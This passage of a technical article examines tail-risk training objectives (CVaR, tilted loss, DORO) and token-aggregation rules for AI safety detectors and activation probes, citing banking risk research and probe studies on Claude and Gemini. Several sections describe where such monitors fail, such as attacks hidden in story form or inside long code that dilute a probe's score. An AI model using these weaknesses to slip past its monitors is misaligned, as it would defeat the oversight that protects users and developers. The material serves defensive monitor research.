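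When ξ is zero, the last formula becomes u + σ(1 + log r).

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 losses, or 5%, exceed a threshold of 3, by an average of 1. At α = 0.1%, r is 5%/0.1%, or 50. The table shows how the result depends on the standard deviation of the 500 excesses.

| Standard deviation of the excesses | Shape ξ | CVaR, α = 0.1% | CVaR, α = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.15 | 9.4 | 21.5 |
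| 1.4 | 0.24 | 10.6 | 32.8 |

The estimate at α = 0.1% now uses 500 losses instead of ten. The last column covers the worst one in 100,000 losses. A sample of 10,000 would not be expected to include a loss that rare, and a modest change in the excesses nearly triples the estimate. With only 50 exponential excesses, their standard deviation would typically vary by about 0.2 through chance alone, which is the difference between one row and the next.

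The threshold must be high enough for the Pareto curve to fit, but raising it leaves fewer excesses to estimate the curve from. The method assumes that losses are independent draws from a single, unchanging distribution. It also needs ξ below 1 so that the mean excess is finite, and the fourth step needs ξ below 0.5 so that the variance is finite. Pérez Mendoza and Godin use a statistical test to choose the threshold, but note that passing it does not prove that the tail follows the curve.

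A detector's losses could easily violate these assumptions. The moderately large losses may come from ambiguous prompts and the largest from an unfamiliar style of attack, in which case the moderate losses give no information about the largest. O'Brien and Szerszen found a similar problem when they combined GARCH with extreme value theory to estimate expected shortfall. The estimates were reasonably close to actual losses before the crisis but imprecise and too low during it.

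### Training on an extrapolated tail

Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested whether extrapolation makes CVaR a better training objective. They trained neural networks to hedge an option, a contract that could require a large payment if a share price jumped. One network minimised the ordinary CVaR of the hedging losses at α = 0.1%, and another minimised the extrapolated version. The networks and simulated price paths were otherwise the same. When no threshold passed the statistical test, the second method used ordinary CVaR.

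In four runs of each method, the extrapolated objective reduced CVaR on validation data faster and more consistently for about the first 15 passes through the data. After about 20 passes, the methods differed little. In a later test, the researchers compared hedging losses on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths where the option's payout was in the top 0.1%.

| Hedging loss | Ordinary CVaR | Extrapolated CVaR |
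|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths, maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The advantage on extreme paths persisted with 50,000 to 400,000 training paths, though more data did not clearly improve either method. The result is encouraging for tail training, but the extreme paths were those with the largest payments, not the largest hedging losses. If the two networks have a similar CVaR overall, as the validation results suggest, the second may have reduced losses on these paths by increasing them on others. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the gain as an equal reduction in overall risk. Training and test paths also came from the same simulated market, so the experiment did not test the changing conditions that made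 the banks' models fail.

### Scoring a tail forecast

If two methods give different estimates of the same tail, a developer needs a way to tell which is better. For some quantities, a scoring rule can do this. It penalizes each forecast once the outcome is known, and the true value has the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call such quantities elicitable. The mean is elicitable because average squared error is lowest at the mean, and a probability is elicitable because average cross-entropy is lowest at the true probability.

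VaR is elicitable too. For a forecast v and an actual loss ℓ, a suitable penalty is v + max(0, ℓ − v)/α, which CVaR training also uses. The average penalty is lowest when v equals VaR, and that lowest average is CVaR. Training can therefore minimise CVaR even though Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that no scoring rule exists for CVaR alone.

A small example with α set to 50% shows why. A batch with losses of 2, 2, 2 and 2 and a batch with losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4 both have a CVaR of 2. If a scoring rule gave the lowest penalty to a forecast of 2 on each batch, it would also do so on the two batches together, because the combined penalty is the average of the separate ones. But the combined CVaR is 2.5, the average of the four largest losses (4, 2, 2 and 2).

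Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that a scoring rule does exist for VaR and CVaR together. When CVaR is positive, one such rule for the pair of forecasts v and e is

log e + [v + max(0, ℓ − v)/α]/e

For the ten losses used earlier (nine of 0.1 and one of 5, with α = 20%), the correct values are v = 0.1 and e = 2.55, which give an average penalty of 1.94. With the same v, the average penalty rises to 2.12 if e is 5 and to 2.55 if e is 1.

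Regulators planned to keep backtesting VaR even as they moved capital requirements to expected shortfall. *In-depth introduction*, a Risk.net article, says this combination looked odd to some. For detectors, elicitability matters when someone compares two estimates of one detector's tail. A developer can still calculate CVaR for two detectors on the same test set and prefer the one with the lower figure.

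### Which lessons carry over to detectors

Detector developers have two advantages over banks. The first is that they can cap the loss. If they keep the probability a detector gives the right answer at or above 0.01%, cross-entropy can't exceed about 9.2. With ten examples in the tail, the standard error of CVaR is then at most about 2.9, whatever the shape of the tail. That is still a wide margin, but the cap rules out the infinite standard errors possible with heavy tails.

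The second advantage is that developers can get much more data. A bank gains about 250 trading days of data a year, while a developer can use a language model to write a million test prompts. At α = 0.1%, a million prompts put 1,000 examples in the tail, and the standard error is a tenth of what it would be with 10,000 prompts.

This holds only if the examples are independent. Suppose a set of 10,000 prompts consists of 100 attacks, each worded in 100 ways, and the losses on two versions of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5. The standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of 10,000/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 198. Similarly, the exceptions that banks suffered in clusters were less informative than the same number spread over many years.

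A continuous score also provides more information than a count of failures. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used continuous scores to forecast rare behaviour in language models. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a given harmful output, even if it never did so in testing. They then used extreme value theory to extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities would grow with the number of queries. With this method they could predict the emergence of behaviours such as help with dangerous chemistry at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A developer could apply the same method to a detector's scores on harmful prompts, to forecast how close the detector would come to classifying any of a million such prompts as harmless.

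Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center compared ways to estimate the probability of very rare outputs from small language models. Fitting a distribution to the models' internal values and extrapolating it worked better than simple random sampling, but not as well as importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects for having favoured them. However, importance sampling requires knowing precisely how likely each input is, and nobody knows this for the prompts that people will send to a deployed model.

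That missing description is the most discouraging part of the banks' experience for detectors. Testing on ten times as many prompts gives a more precise estimate of the tail for those prompts, but not for the prompts users will send next year. The selected Gemini probe missed attacks disguised as stories far more often than short attacks, so its tail would change greatly if such stories became common. Banks learned of each exception within a day and could eventually adjust, whereas a developer may never learn that a monitor has missed an attack.

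One precaution from banking is to calibrate to the worst conditions on record rather than the most recent ones. For a detector, this could mean estimating tail loss on the most successful attack campaign so far instead of on recent traffic. This approach would still offer little protection against a new kind of attack, just as a stress period chosen in 2006 would not have included the financial crisis that followed.

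Another problem is that people respond to the measure. Chen, Stadje and Zhang (2020), in *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization*, model a company whose owners keep any surplus but lose nothing more once it defaults. The company chooses the same portfolio whether the limit is on VaR or on a form of expected shortfall. Either limit lowers the chance of default, but the company still loses everything in the worst scenarios because its owners have no reason to make a default less severe. In an earlier model, where the company's objective covered all its assets, expected shortfall gave better protection than VaR.

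Attackers have even more freedom than these owners, since they can also make a rare failure common by repeating whatever wording the detector misses.

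## Sensitivity to wrong labels and outlying examples

A high loss can mean that the detector is wrong or that the label is wrong, and a tail objective adds weight to the example in either case. Suppose a training set has 10,000 conversations, of which 50 have the wrong label, and a detector always gives the true answer a probability of 99%. Its loss is 0.01 on each correct label and 4.6 on each wrong one. At α = 1%, the tail holds the 100 highest losses, including all 50 wrong labels, so 0.5% of the data gets half the weight.

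Under the tilted loss at t = 1, each example's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the probability the detector assigned to its label. That is 100 for a wrong label and about 1 for a correct one, so the 50 wrong labels get a third of the total weight. The maximum loss depends only on the wrong labels.

The last column of the table shows the confidence in the true answer that minimises each objective, if the detector can't tell which labels are wrong and has to be equally confident about every conversation.

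| Objective | Weight on the 50 wrong labels | Their share of the total pull | Best confidence in the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5% | 33% | 99.5% |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 33% | 98% | 93% |
| Tilted loss, t = 2 | 98% | over 99.9% | 85% |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Maximum | 100% | 100% | 50% |

When some labels are wrong, CVaR and the maximum both give a lower loss to a detector that answers 50% for every example than to one that is always right. The tilted loss only lowers the detector's confidence, which a new threshold can correct. A detector with spare capacity can instead memorise the wrong labels, and a small one may shift its decision boundary to fit them.

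A wider tail reduces the wrong labels' share of the weight. At α = 5%, they have 10% of the weight, and the loss is lowest when the detector's confidence is 90%. Under the tilted loss, wrong labels get more weight as the detector improves. If its confidence rises from 99% to 99.9%, their share of the weight at t = 1 rises from 33% to 83%.

### The influence of one example

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, call a risk estimate robust if a small change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate, however large the sample. By their measure of distance, moving 0.1% of the losses is a small change no matter how far they move.

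The influence function measures the effect of a single example. Let F be the distribution of losses, and mix in a small share ε of examples with loss z. The influence of z is

IF(z) = limit as ε → 0 of [ρ((1 − ε)F + ε at z) − ρ(F)] / ε

Adding one example to a large sample of N changes the risk by roughly IF(z)/N. For CVaR, the formula works out as

IF(z) = VaR + max(0, z − VaR)/α − CVaR

so each extra unit of loss beyond VaR has 1/α times the effect that it has on the average. The table applies the definition to exponentially distributed losses with an average of 1.

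| Measure | Influence of a loss of 10 | Influence of a loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9 | 19 |
| VaR, α = 1% | 99 | 99 |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 538 | 1,538 |
| Tilted loss, t = 0.5 | 146 | 22,024 |

The influence function of VaR has an upper limit, while that of the tilted loss grows exponentially with the example's loss. An example with a loss above the current highest has infinite influence on the maximum, because it alone moves the maximum all the way to its own loss.

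Cont and colleagues illustrate the difference with 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives at the bank Société Générale. VaR at α = 1% was $8.9 million and expected shortfall was $9.3 million. By the formula above, one additional scenario with a loss of $20 million would raise expected shortfall by about 12%.

### A conflict between subadditivity and robustness

Cont and colleagues prove that this sensitivity comes with subadditivity, one of the coherence axioms. Their theorem covers risk measures that are weighted averages of VaRs at different levels, estimated directly from past losses. The ordinary average and CVaR both have this form. The argument has three steps:

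1. The estimate is robust only if the weights are zero near the extreme ends of the distribution. Otherwise, a few losses of unlimited size can move it by any amount.
2. The measure is subadditive only if the weights never fall as losses get worse.
3. Weights that never fall can be zero at the worst end only if they are zero everywhere.

No measure in this class can therefore be both subadditive and robust. Cont and colleagues suggest giving up subadditivity and averaging the VaRs between two tail fractions, such as 0.01% and 1%, which leaves out the most extreme losses. They point out that in a sample of N losses, the result is indistinguishable from ordinary expected shortfall if the lower fraction is less than 1/N. So under their definition, one estimate can be robust and another not, even though a developer would get practically the same number from both.

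Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object that the definition is too strict. Under the usual distance, any distribution, however heavy its tail, is arbitrarily close to distributions with bounded losses. A measure that must give similar values to nearby distributions therefore can't respond to the tail. Even the ordinary average fails the test, so CVaR's failure is little reason to choose the average instead.

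Robustness can instead be measured by a proposed index, 1/p, where p is the smallest power for which the risk is finite whenever the average of |loss|^p is finite. The index is at most 1 for any convex, law-invariant risk measure. It is 1 for the average and CVaR, and 1/2 for the average plus a multiple of the downside standard deviation. It is 0 for the tilted loss and the maximum, because no finite p guarantees that they are finite.

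The index measures how fast influence grows with the size of a loss, but it doesn't depend on α. CVaR scores 1 at both α = 50% and α = 0.1%, although a wrong label in the tail has 500 times as much weight at 0.1%.

Capping cross-entropy at 9.2 lets CVaR pass even the strict test, because no example can then have unlimited influence. The cap makes less difference in practice, since changing 0.1% of the labels can still move CVaR at α = 1% by up to 0.92, compared with 0.009 for the average.

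### Why optimising VaR gives fragile results

The results above concern the risk of a fixed portfolio. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, point out that once a regulator adopts a risk measure, banks choose portfolios that score well on it. They therefore ask what happens to a portfolio optimised for a risk measure when the underlying model is slightly wrong. In the problems they study, portfolios optimised for VaR are generally fragile to such errors, while those optimised for expected shortfall are generally robust.

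In one of the problems, an investor is paid to take on losses and must raise a certain sum without losing more than a fixed amount in any scenario. Suppose the sum is 20, the limit is 100 and α is 5%. The market pays between 0.5 and 1.5 per unit of expected loss, depending on the scenario, and every price in that range is equally likely.

VaR ignores the worst 5% of outcomes, so the investor who minimises it accepts the full loss of 100 in the 5% of scenarios that pay best. This raises 0.05 × 1.475 × 100, or about 7.4, and the investor raises the rest by accepting a loss of 13.6 in every other scenario. The investor who minimises expected shortfall gains nothing by moving losses into the tail, and accepts a loss of 20 in every scenario.

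| | Minimising VaR | Minimising expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in 95% of scenarios | 13.6 | 20 |
| Loss in the best-paid 5% | 100 | 20 |
| VaR, if the model is right | 13.6 | 20 |
| VaR, if the best-paid scenarios have a 5.1% chance | 100 | 20 |
| Expected shortfall, if the model is right | 100 | 20 |

A model error of a tenth of a percentage point multiplies the first investor's VaR by seven. Some solutions for expected shortfall also include a large loss in a few scenarios, but expected shortfall already counts that loss, so a small change in the loss's probability has a small effect.

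The theorem of Cont and colleagues matters when a developer estimates the tail loss of a finished detector, because a few wrong test labels can distort the estimate. The result of Embrechts and colleagues applies to training, where the optimiser can improve the objective by allowing large losses that the objective doesn't count. For example, minimising VaR at α = 5% could produce a detector that misses a kind of attack making up just under 5% of the data, and its VaR would jump if that kind became slightly more common.

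This doesn't make CVaR safe to use when some labels are wrong. Embrechts and colleagues prove that the discrepancy vanishes as the model error shrinks to zero, but they don't say how large it is for a given error. Wrong labels on 0.5% of the data are a small error by most standards, yet they make up half of a 1% tail.

### Training on noisy data

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, to test the effect of bad data. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases with each of three objectives: average loss, CVaR and a related objective called χ²-DRO. The two tail objectives gave lower accuracy than average loss, both overall and on the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their losses still fell steadily, so the optimiser was working as intended.

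The researchers then removed the 200 cases with the highest loss under an ordinary model, retrained it and repeated this until 1,000 cases were gone. On the remaining data, the tail objectives were accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, training on average loss performed only slightly worse, while the tail objectives again became much less accurate and less stable.

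The label flips are better evidence than the removal step, which discarded a fifth of the data. A case can have a high loss even when the record is correct, because the defendant did something unlikely. Removing such cases makes the task easier for any objective that concentrates on hard ones.

Sampling helps to explain the jumps. With the 50 wrong labels from the earlier example, a random batch of 1,000 conversations contains five wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. At α = 1%, the tail of the batch contains ten conversations, so wrong labels commonly make up about 30% to 70% of it, and the direction of each training step changes with that share.

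These swings occurred within training runs, which implies that the final detector depends on when training stops. They don't show how much finished detectors differ between runs, and evidence on that is thin and mixed. The tail-trained language models of Liu, Wu and colleagues differed little across five random seeds, but their training signal came from a reward model, not from human labels on individual examples.

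In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) tested average loss and a distributionally robust method by Namkoong and Duchi on a dataset about HIV-1 in which one class had a twentieth as many examples as the other. When they reshuffled 30% of the labels, accuracy on the rare class fell from 50.3% to 24.0% with average loss and from 62.2% to 5.1% with the robust method. The robust method failed consistently, with a reported spread of only 1.4 percentage points on the noisy data, compared with 1.8 for average loss.

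### Discarding the highest losses

The method that Zhai and colleagues propose, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), discards the very highest losses before it takes the tail. The developer chooses a discard fraction ε, and each training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the losses in a batch of n examples and sort them.
2. Discard the εn highest, rounded down to a whole number.
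3. Find the CVaR cut-off for the remaining examples.
4. Update the detector to reduce the CVaR of those examples.

With 50 wrong labels among 10,000 conversations and all the data in one batch, setting ε to 0.5% removes exactly the wrong labels. At ε = 0.3%, 20 of them remain and make up about a fifth of the tail. Zhai and colleagues therefore advise setting ε no lower than the true noise level, which the developer usually doesn't know. Small batches also cause problems, because at ε = 0.5% the method discards nothing from a batch of fewer than 200 examples.

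Training on the original COMPAS data was more accurate and more stable with DORO than with the plain tail objectives. Zhai and colleagues also report improvements on the CelebA and CivilComments benchmarks. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to a Bayesian method.

Discarding losses partly restores the incentive that makes VaR fragile. A detector trained with ε = 1% is not penalized for failing completely on the worst 1% of examples, so training does not push it to handle them. If the share of complete failures later grew to 1.1%, the objective would rise gradually instead of jumping, because the extra failures would enter an average.

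Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that CVaR and similar measures are a poor basis for methods that handle both corrupted training data and later changes in the inputs, because these measures can amplify outliers. They treat the two problems separately. They model later changes as an opponent who can move examples a limited average distance but can't give a few of them extra weight. To handle corruption, they use robust statistics to estimate what the clean inputs would have contributed to each training step. They prove that the error is at most proportional to √ε, where ε is now the corrupted share, so cutting the corruption to a quarter halves the bound. The proof covers linear models with losses such as cross-entropy, so it applies to a linear probe but not to a neural text classifier.

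### Negative tilt

The tilted loss with a negative t suppresses outliers more smoothly. Li, Beirami and colleagues use t = −2. With cross-entropy, this makes each example's weight proportional to the square of the probability the model gives its label. In the example of 10,000 conversations, the 50 mislabeled ones together would get less than a millionth of the total weight.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, after replacing some of the labels at random.

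| Test accuracy | 20% noise | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 77.5% | 71.9% | 28.4% |
| Tilted loss, t = −2 | 79.5% | 76.8% | 45.5% |
| Average loss, clean examples only | 82.8% | 82.0% | 79.2% |

The method handles random errors better than errors that follow a pattern. In a separate regression test, it could overfit when there were many large errors that followed a pattern. Safety labels may well contain patterned errors, for example if annotators misread an instruction and mark every question about poisons as harmful.

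A negative tilt also suppresses rare attacks that the detector handles badly, which defeats the purpose of a tail objective. Li, Beirami and colleagues address this by tilting at two levels. They summarise the losses within each class with a negative tilt, which plays down outliers, then combine the class results with a positive tilt, which gives more weight to the class with the higher loss. On the noisy HIV-1 data, this raised accuracy on the rare class to 77.8%, compared with 24.0% for average loss. The method protects only groups that the developer has named, so it can still treat an unnamed kind of attack within the harmful class as noise.

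### When a wrong label and a new attack have the same loss

Suppose a detector gives a harm score of 1% to two conversations labeled "harmful". One is an innocent chemistry question that was mislabeled, and the other is a new kind of attack that was labeled correctly. Both have a loss of 4.6, so no rule based only on losses can distinguish them.

If the training set contains 50 new attacks and 50 wrongly labeled examples, CVaR at α = 1% splits the weight equally between the two groups. DORO with ε = 1% discards all 100 examples, and with ε = 0.5% it discards 50 of them arbitrarily. Without other information about the examples, the developer has to choose between learning from the errors and ignoring the attacks.

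The identity of the annotator is one such piece of information. Li, Beirami and colleagues simulated 100 annotators for CIFAR-10, 20 always right and 80 answering at random. They applied the negative tilt to each annotator's overall loss instead of to single examples. Accuracy reached 82.5%, as high as when the unreliable annotators were removed entirely. A rare attack labeled by a reliable annotator would keep its weight under this scheme.

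Soft labels reflect disagreement between annotators. If three out of four people call a conversation harmful, the developer can train on a label of 0.75 instead of 1 or 0. A score of 99% then gives a loss of 1.16, compared with 4.6 if the developer had used only the dissenter's label. But even the best possible score, 75%, gives a loss of 0.56. This minimum doesn't affect training on the average, because the detector can't change it. Under a tail objective, the minimum would push disputed conversations into the tail even when the detector matched the votes exactly. Subtracting the minimum from each loss solves this, since a perfect match then has a loss of zero.

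Wrong labels collect in the tail, so reviewers can find and relabel them by checking the examples with the highest losses. In the original example, reviewing the 100 highest losses would uncover all 50 errors, while reviewing 100 random conversations would uncover an average of 0.5. If the reviewers mislabelled 5% of the high-loss conversations, about five wrong labels would remain, and their share of the weight under CVaR at α = 1% would fall from 50% to 5%. A reviewer can also recognise a new attack and keep it in the training data.

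The review has to use losses from a detector that did not train on the conversations being reviewed. Neural networks can memorise wrong labels, and a memorised error has a low loss, so it drops out of the tail. A developer can avoid this by splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with a detector trained on the others.

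## Averages and maxima across the tokens of one conversation

One dangerous paragraph makes a long conversation harmful even if the rest is innocent, so a label that is right for the conversation can be wrong for most of its tokens. An activation probe can score every token, so its developer needs a way to combine thousands of scores, or thousands of losses, into one number. The options resemble those for training examples: an average, the maximum, or a soft maximum, which is an average that gives high values more weight.

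Developers have not settled on one rule for scoring a conversation from its tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the choice as a design decision and describes three options: using only the last token, averaging the scores of all tokens, or learning how much weight to give each token.

### Dilution and length

Suppose a probe gives harmless tokens log-odds of harm that vary around −3, with a standard deviation of 1. A harmful passage of 20 tokens has log-odds that vary around 1, with the same spread. If the scores are independent, the typical results are:

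| Rule | 1,000 tokens, all harmless | 1,000 tokens with the passage | 1 million tokens, all harmless | 1 million tokens with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.00 | −2.92 | −3.00 | −2.9999 |
| Maximum | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Highest average of 10 neighbouring tokens | −2.0 | 1.3 | −1.5 | 1.3 |

The passage raises the mean by 0.08 in the 1,000-token text and by 0.00008 in the million-token text. Chance variation in the mean shrinks more slowly, from about 0.03 to 0.001, so the passage stands out a little in the shorter text and is undetectable in the longer one.

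The maximum picks up the passage at either length, but it also rises with length even when all the text is harmless, because more tokens give more chances of an unusually high score. An alarm threshold of 1 would flag about 3% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens and practically all of those with a million.

Averaging the scores of 10 neighbouring tokens cuts the chance variation to about a third and leaves the passage's score almost unchanged, so a threshold of 0 works at both lengths. The window must not be much longer than the passage, because the surrounding tokens would then dilute its score. With a 200-token window, the window containing the passage would average about −2.6, barely above the highest window in a million harmless tokens, at about −2.7. In real text, neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so averaging removes less of the chance variation than in this example.

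In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues encountered dilution with probes for requests about biological weapons. They trained a probe on the mean activations of each of about 70,000 prompts. When they also scored new prompts by the mean, the probe did worse than the smallest text classifier they tested, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. They then scored each token with the same kind of probe and took the highest value of a moving average that weights the current token's score and the previous average equally. This version did better than a classifier that used about 2% as much compute as the main model, and worse than one that used about 9%.

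### Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues changed the training loss as well as the scoring. Their probe has to raise an alarm while the language model is still writing, so it makes a prediction at every token, but each training conversation has only one label. The loss for a conversation of T tokens takes four steps:

1. Compute the log-odds of harm at each token.
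2. Average each token's log-odds with those of the 15 tokens before it. Call the result mₜ.
3. Turn mₜ into a probability and compute its cross-entropy loss ℓₜ against the conversation's label.
4. Add up the losses, each multiplied by a weight wₜ.

The weights are the softmax of the averaged log-odds:

wₜ = exp(mₜ/τ) / [exp(m₁₆/τ) + … + exp(m_T/τ)]

The temperature τ was 1 in the main tests. With a very small τ, only the position with the highest predicted harm would count, and with a very large τ, all positions would count equally. Averaging in the second step prevents a single token with an unusually high score from setting off an alarm by itself.

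Tokens with higher predicted harm get more weight because the conversation's label is unreliable for individual tokens. Cunningham and colleagues imagine two conversations with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy would train the probe to give the opening a 50% chance of harm, since it appears once with each label. With softmax weighting, the probe can score the opening as harmless and incur almost no loss, because positions with low log-odds get very little weight.

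A conversation with four positions shows how this differs from CVaR. The averaged log-odds are −3 at the first three positions and 2 at the last.

| Label of the conversation | Average loss | CVaR, α = 25% | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.32 | 3.05 | 0.18 |
| Harmless | 0.57 | 2.13 | 2.09 |

If the conversation is harmful only at the end, the probe has made no mistakes. CVaR still selects one of the first three positions, where the loss is highest, and trains the probe to classify harmless text as harmful. The softmax gives 98% of the weight to the last position, where the probe's output matches the label.

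If the conversation is harmless, the last position is a false alarm, and the softmax and CVaR nearly coincide. The loss on a harmless label rises with the predicted harm, so the softmax, which weights tokens by predicted harm, resembles CVaR, which weights them by loss. In a harmful conversation, the loss falls as the predicted harm rises, so the softmax acts more like the negative tilt that researchers use to reduce the effect of wrong labels.

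The probe would still incur a high loss on a conversation labelled harmful if it scored every position as harmless. If all four positions had log-odds of −3, the weights would be equal and the loss would be 3.05. Cunningham and colleagues also considered weighting positions by the probe's confidence in either direction, but that would penalise the probe for confidently scoring the opening as harmless.

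### The ablation at a 0.1% refusal rate

To measure the effect of each change, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 with the averaging, with the softmax weighting, with both and with neither. They set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak testing. Each change alone reduced the number of attacks let through, and the two together reduced it most. Their best probe, which read every layer of the model, let through about 1.4% of attacks.

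All the probes had the same refusal rate on ordinary chat, so none could rank higher just by flagging more of it. This control did not cover other kinds of text, and the best probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate text classifiers did. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so the ranking could change against people who adapt their attacks to a particular probe.

The softmax weighting also beat two losses based on a running maximum. The simpler one uses the highest probability so far as the prediction at each point. This suits a system that stops the response after one alarm. However, each training step adjusts the probe only through its highest-scoring position, which can make training difficult. The other loss starts with ordinary predictions and gradually shifts to the running maximum. Cunningham and colleagues also tested averaging windows from 1 to 64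 tokens and found that about 16 worked best.

### Long inputs to Gemini

The conversations in that ablation had at most 20,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini probes on far longer inputs, after training most of the probes only on short prompts. The harmless test set had 812 coding prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful set contained short requests for help with cyberattacks within similarly long bodies of code.

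Their attention probe has ten heads, each of which learns both a value v for every token and a weight a that says how much the token should count. Each head averages the values over the whole text using these weights, and the probe adds up the results. A variant called MultiMax instead takes the highest single value for each head. The probe they selected for further study averages within a window of ten tokens,

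(a₁v₁ + … + a₁₀v₁₀) / (a₁ + … + a₁₀)

and takes the highest result as the window slides along the text.

| Rule in training | Rule in scoring | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Mean, linear probe | Highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention over the whole text | Same | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention over the whole text | Maxima | 0.0% | 43.97% |
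| Maxima | Maxima | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling window | Maxima | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| Rolling window (selected probe) | Same | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long training examples | Same | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Learned weights alone did not prevent dilution. If a head gives each of 20 harmful tokens 3,000 times the weight of a harmless one, those tokens have 98% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 6% in a text of a million. In this comparison, the attention probe raised no alarms on harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks, although Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs.

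The 43.97% false alarm rate came partly from the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues had set on short prompts. The same probe flagged only 1.88% of short harmless prompts. When the researchers gave misses less weight in choosing the threshold, the design trained with attention and scored by maxima flagged 3.82% of the long harmless prompts and missed 2.16% of the long attacks, while the selected design flagged 0.37% and missed 9.96%. A developer who scores by maxima could also raise the threshold for longer texts.

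Training also affected the false-alarm rate. Scoring by maxima gave a rate of 43.97% after training on whole-text averages, but 1.85% after training on rolling windows. This is probably because one extreme token value barely changes an average over thousands of tokens, so training on that average does little to remove such values. In a ten-token window, an extreme value affects the loss much more.

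Intermediate rules did best here because the harmful request was longer than a single token but short compared with the text. The linear probe's moving average was also an intermediate rule, but it smooths independent scores only about as much as a three-token average would. This may partly explain its 13.55% false alarm rate.

The evidence doesn't establish that the rolling window is the best of these rules. The window version flagged 10 of the 812 harmless prompts, and the same design scored by maxima flagged 15. The miss rates are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks, in which case the window version missed seven and the maxima version missed four. Kramár and colleagues preferred the window because its results varied less between training runs. With 20 heads instead of ten, the version scored by maxima flagged 6.53% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.0% for the version scored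 by windows.

An automated search offers some further support for maxima. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Kramár and colleagues kept two designs from the search, and both use maxima over tokens. However, the scoring included some long inputs, so the search favoured designs that could handle length.

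Attention over the whole text worked about as well as the selected probe once training included long examples, but including them made training take 22 times the resources. Windows and maxima are thus useful mainly because they let a probe trained on short texts work on long ones. On 12 public datasets where the training and test texts were similar, whole-text attention did slightly better than windows or maxima.

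### When the whole text matters

Averages can also be better when harm doesn't lie in one passage. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They compared the mean, the maximum, the last token, attention, a softmax-weighted average of the scores and the highest average over a rolling 40-token window. Attention, the softmax and the mean did best and differed only slightly. The maximum and the rolling window came close only on a dataset of medical dialogues.

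McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on its full context, whereas in the medical dialogues a few specific words may be enough to determine them. Their softmax combines the token scores into one prediction, while Anthropic's softmax weights the losses of many separate predictions.

The best rule can differ even between similar tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested how well activations identify sentences about environmental, social and governance issues. The last token worked best for environmental issues, and the maximum worked best for social and governance issues. The paper suggests that the maximum helps when only a few tokens carry a strong signal, but warns that it is more sensitive to outliers than the mean.

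### From tokens to training examples

These results are weak evidence for a tail objective across training examples. The Gemini probes in the table were all trained on average loss, so the fall in misses from 99.13% to 3.03% came from better probe designs, not from extra weight on difficult prompts. Anthropic's softmax weights add up to 1 within each conversation, so they don't give more weight to conversations that the probe handles badly.

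If one harmful passage makes a conversation harmful, the conversation's label is the maximum of its passages' labels. This is a reason to take the maximum of the detector's scores across the conversation's tokens. Worst-case training across examples needs a separate justification, because each example has its own label and an error on one doesn't make the detector wrong about the others.

The two choices can still affect each other. If a probe averages over a million tokens, long attacks will have high losses and CVaR will give them more weight. But in the earlier example, the harmful passage shifts the mean by less than a tenth of the mean's chance variation, and scaling up the probe's weights would enlarge the shift and the variation equally. Emphasizing those conversations would help only if the probe could find a much stronger signal in the activations.

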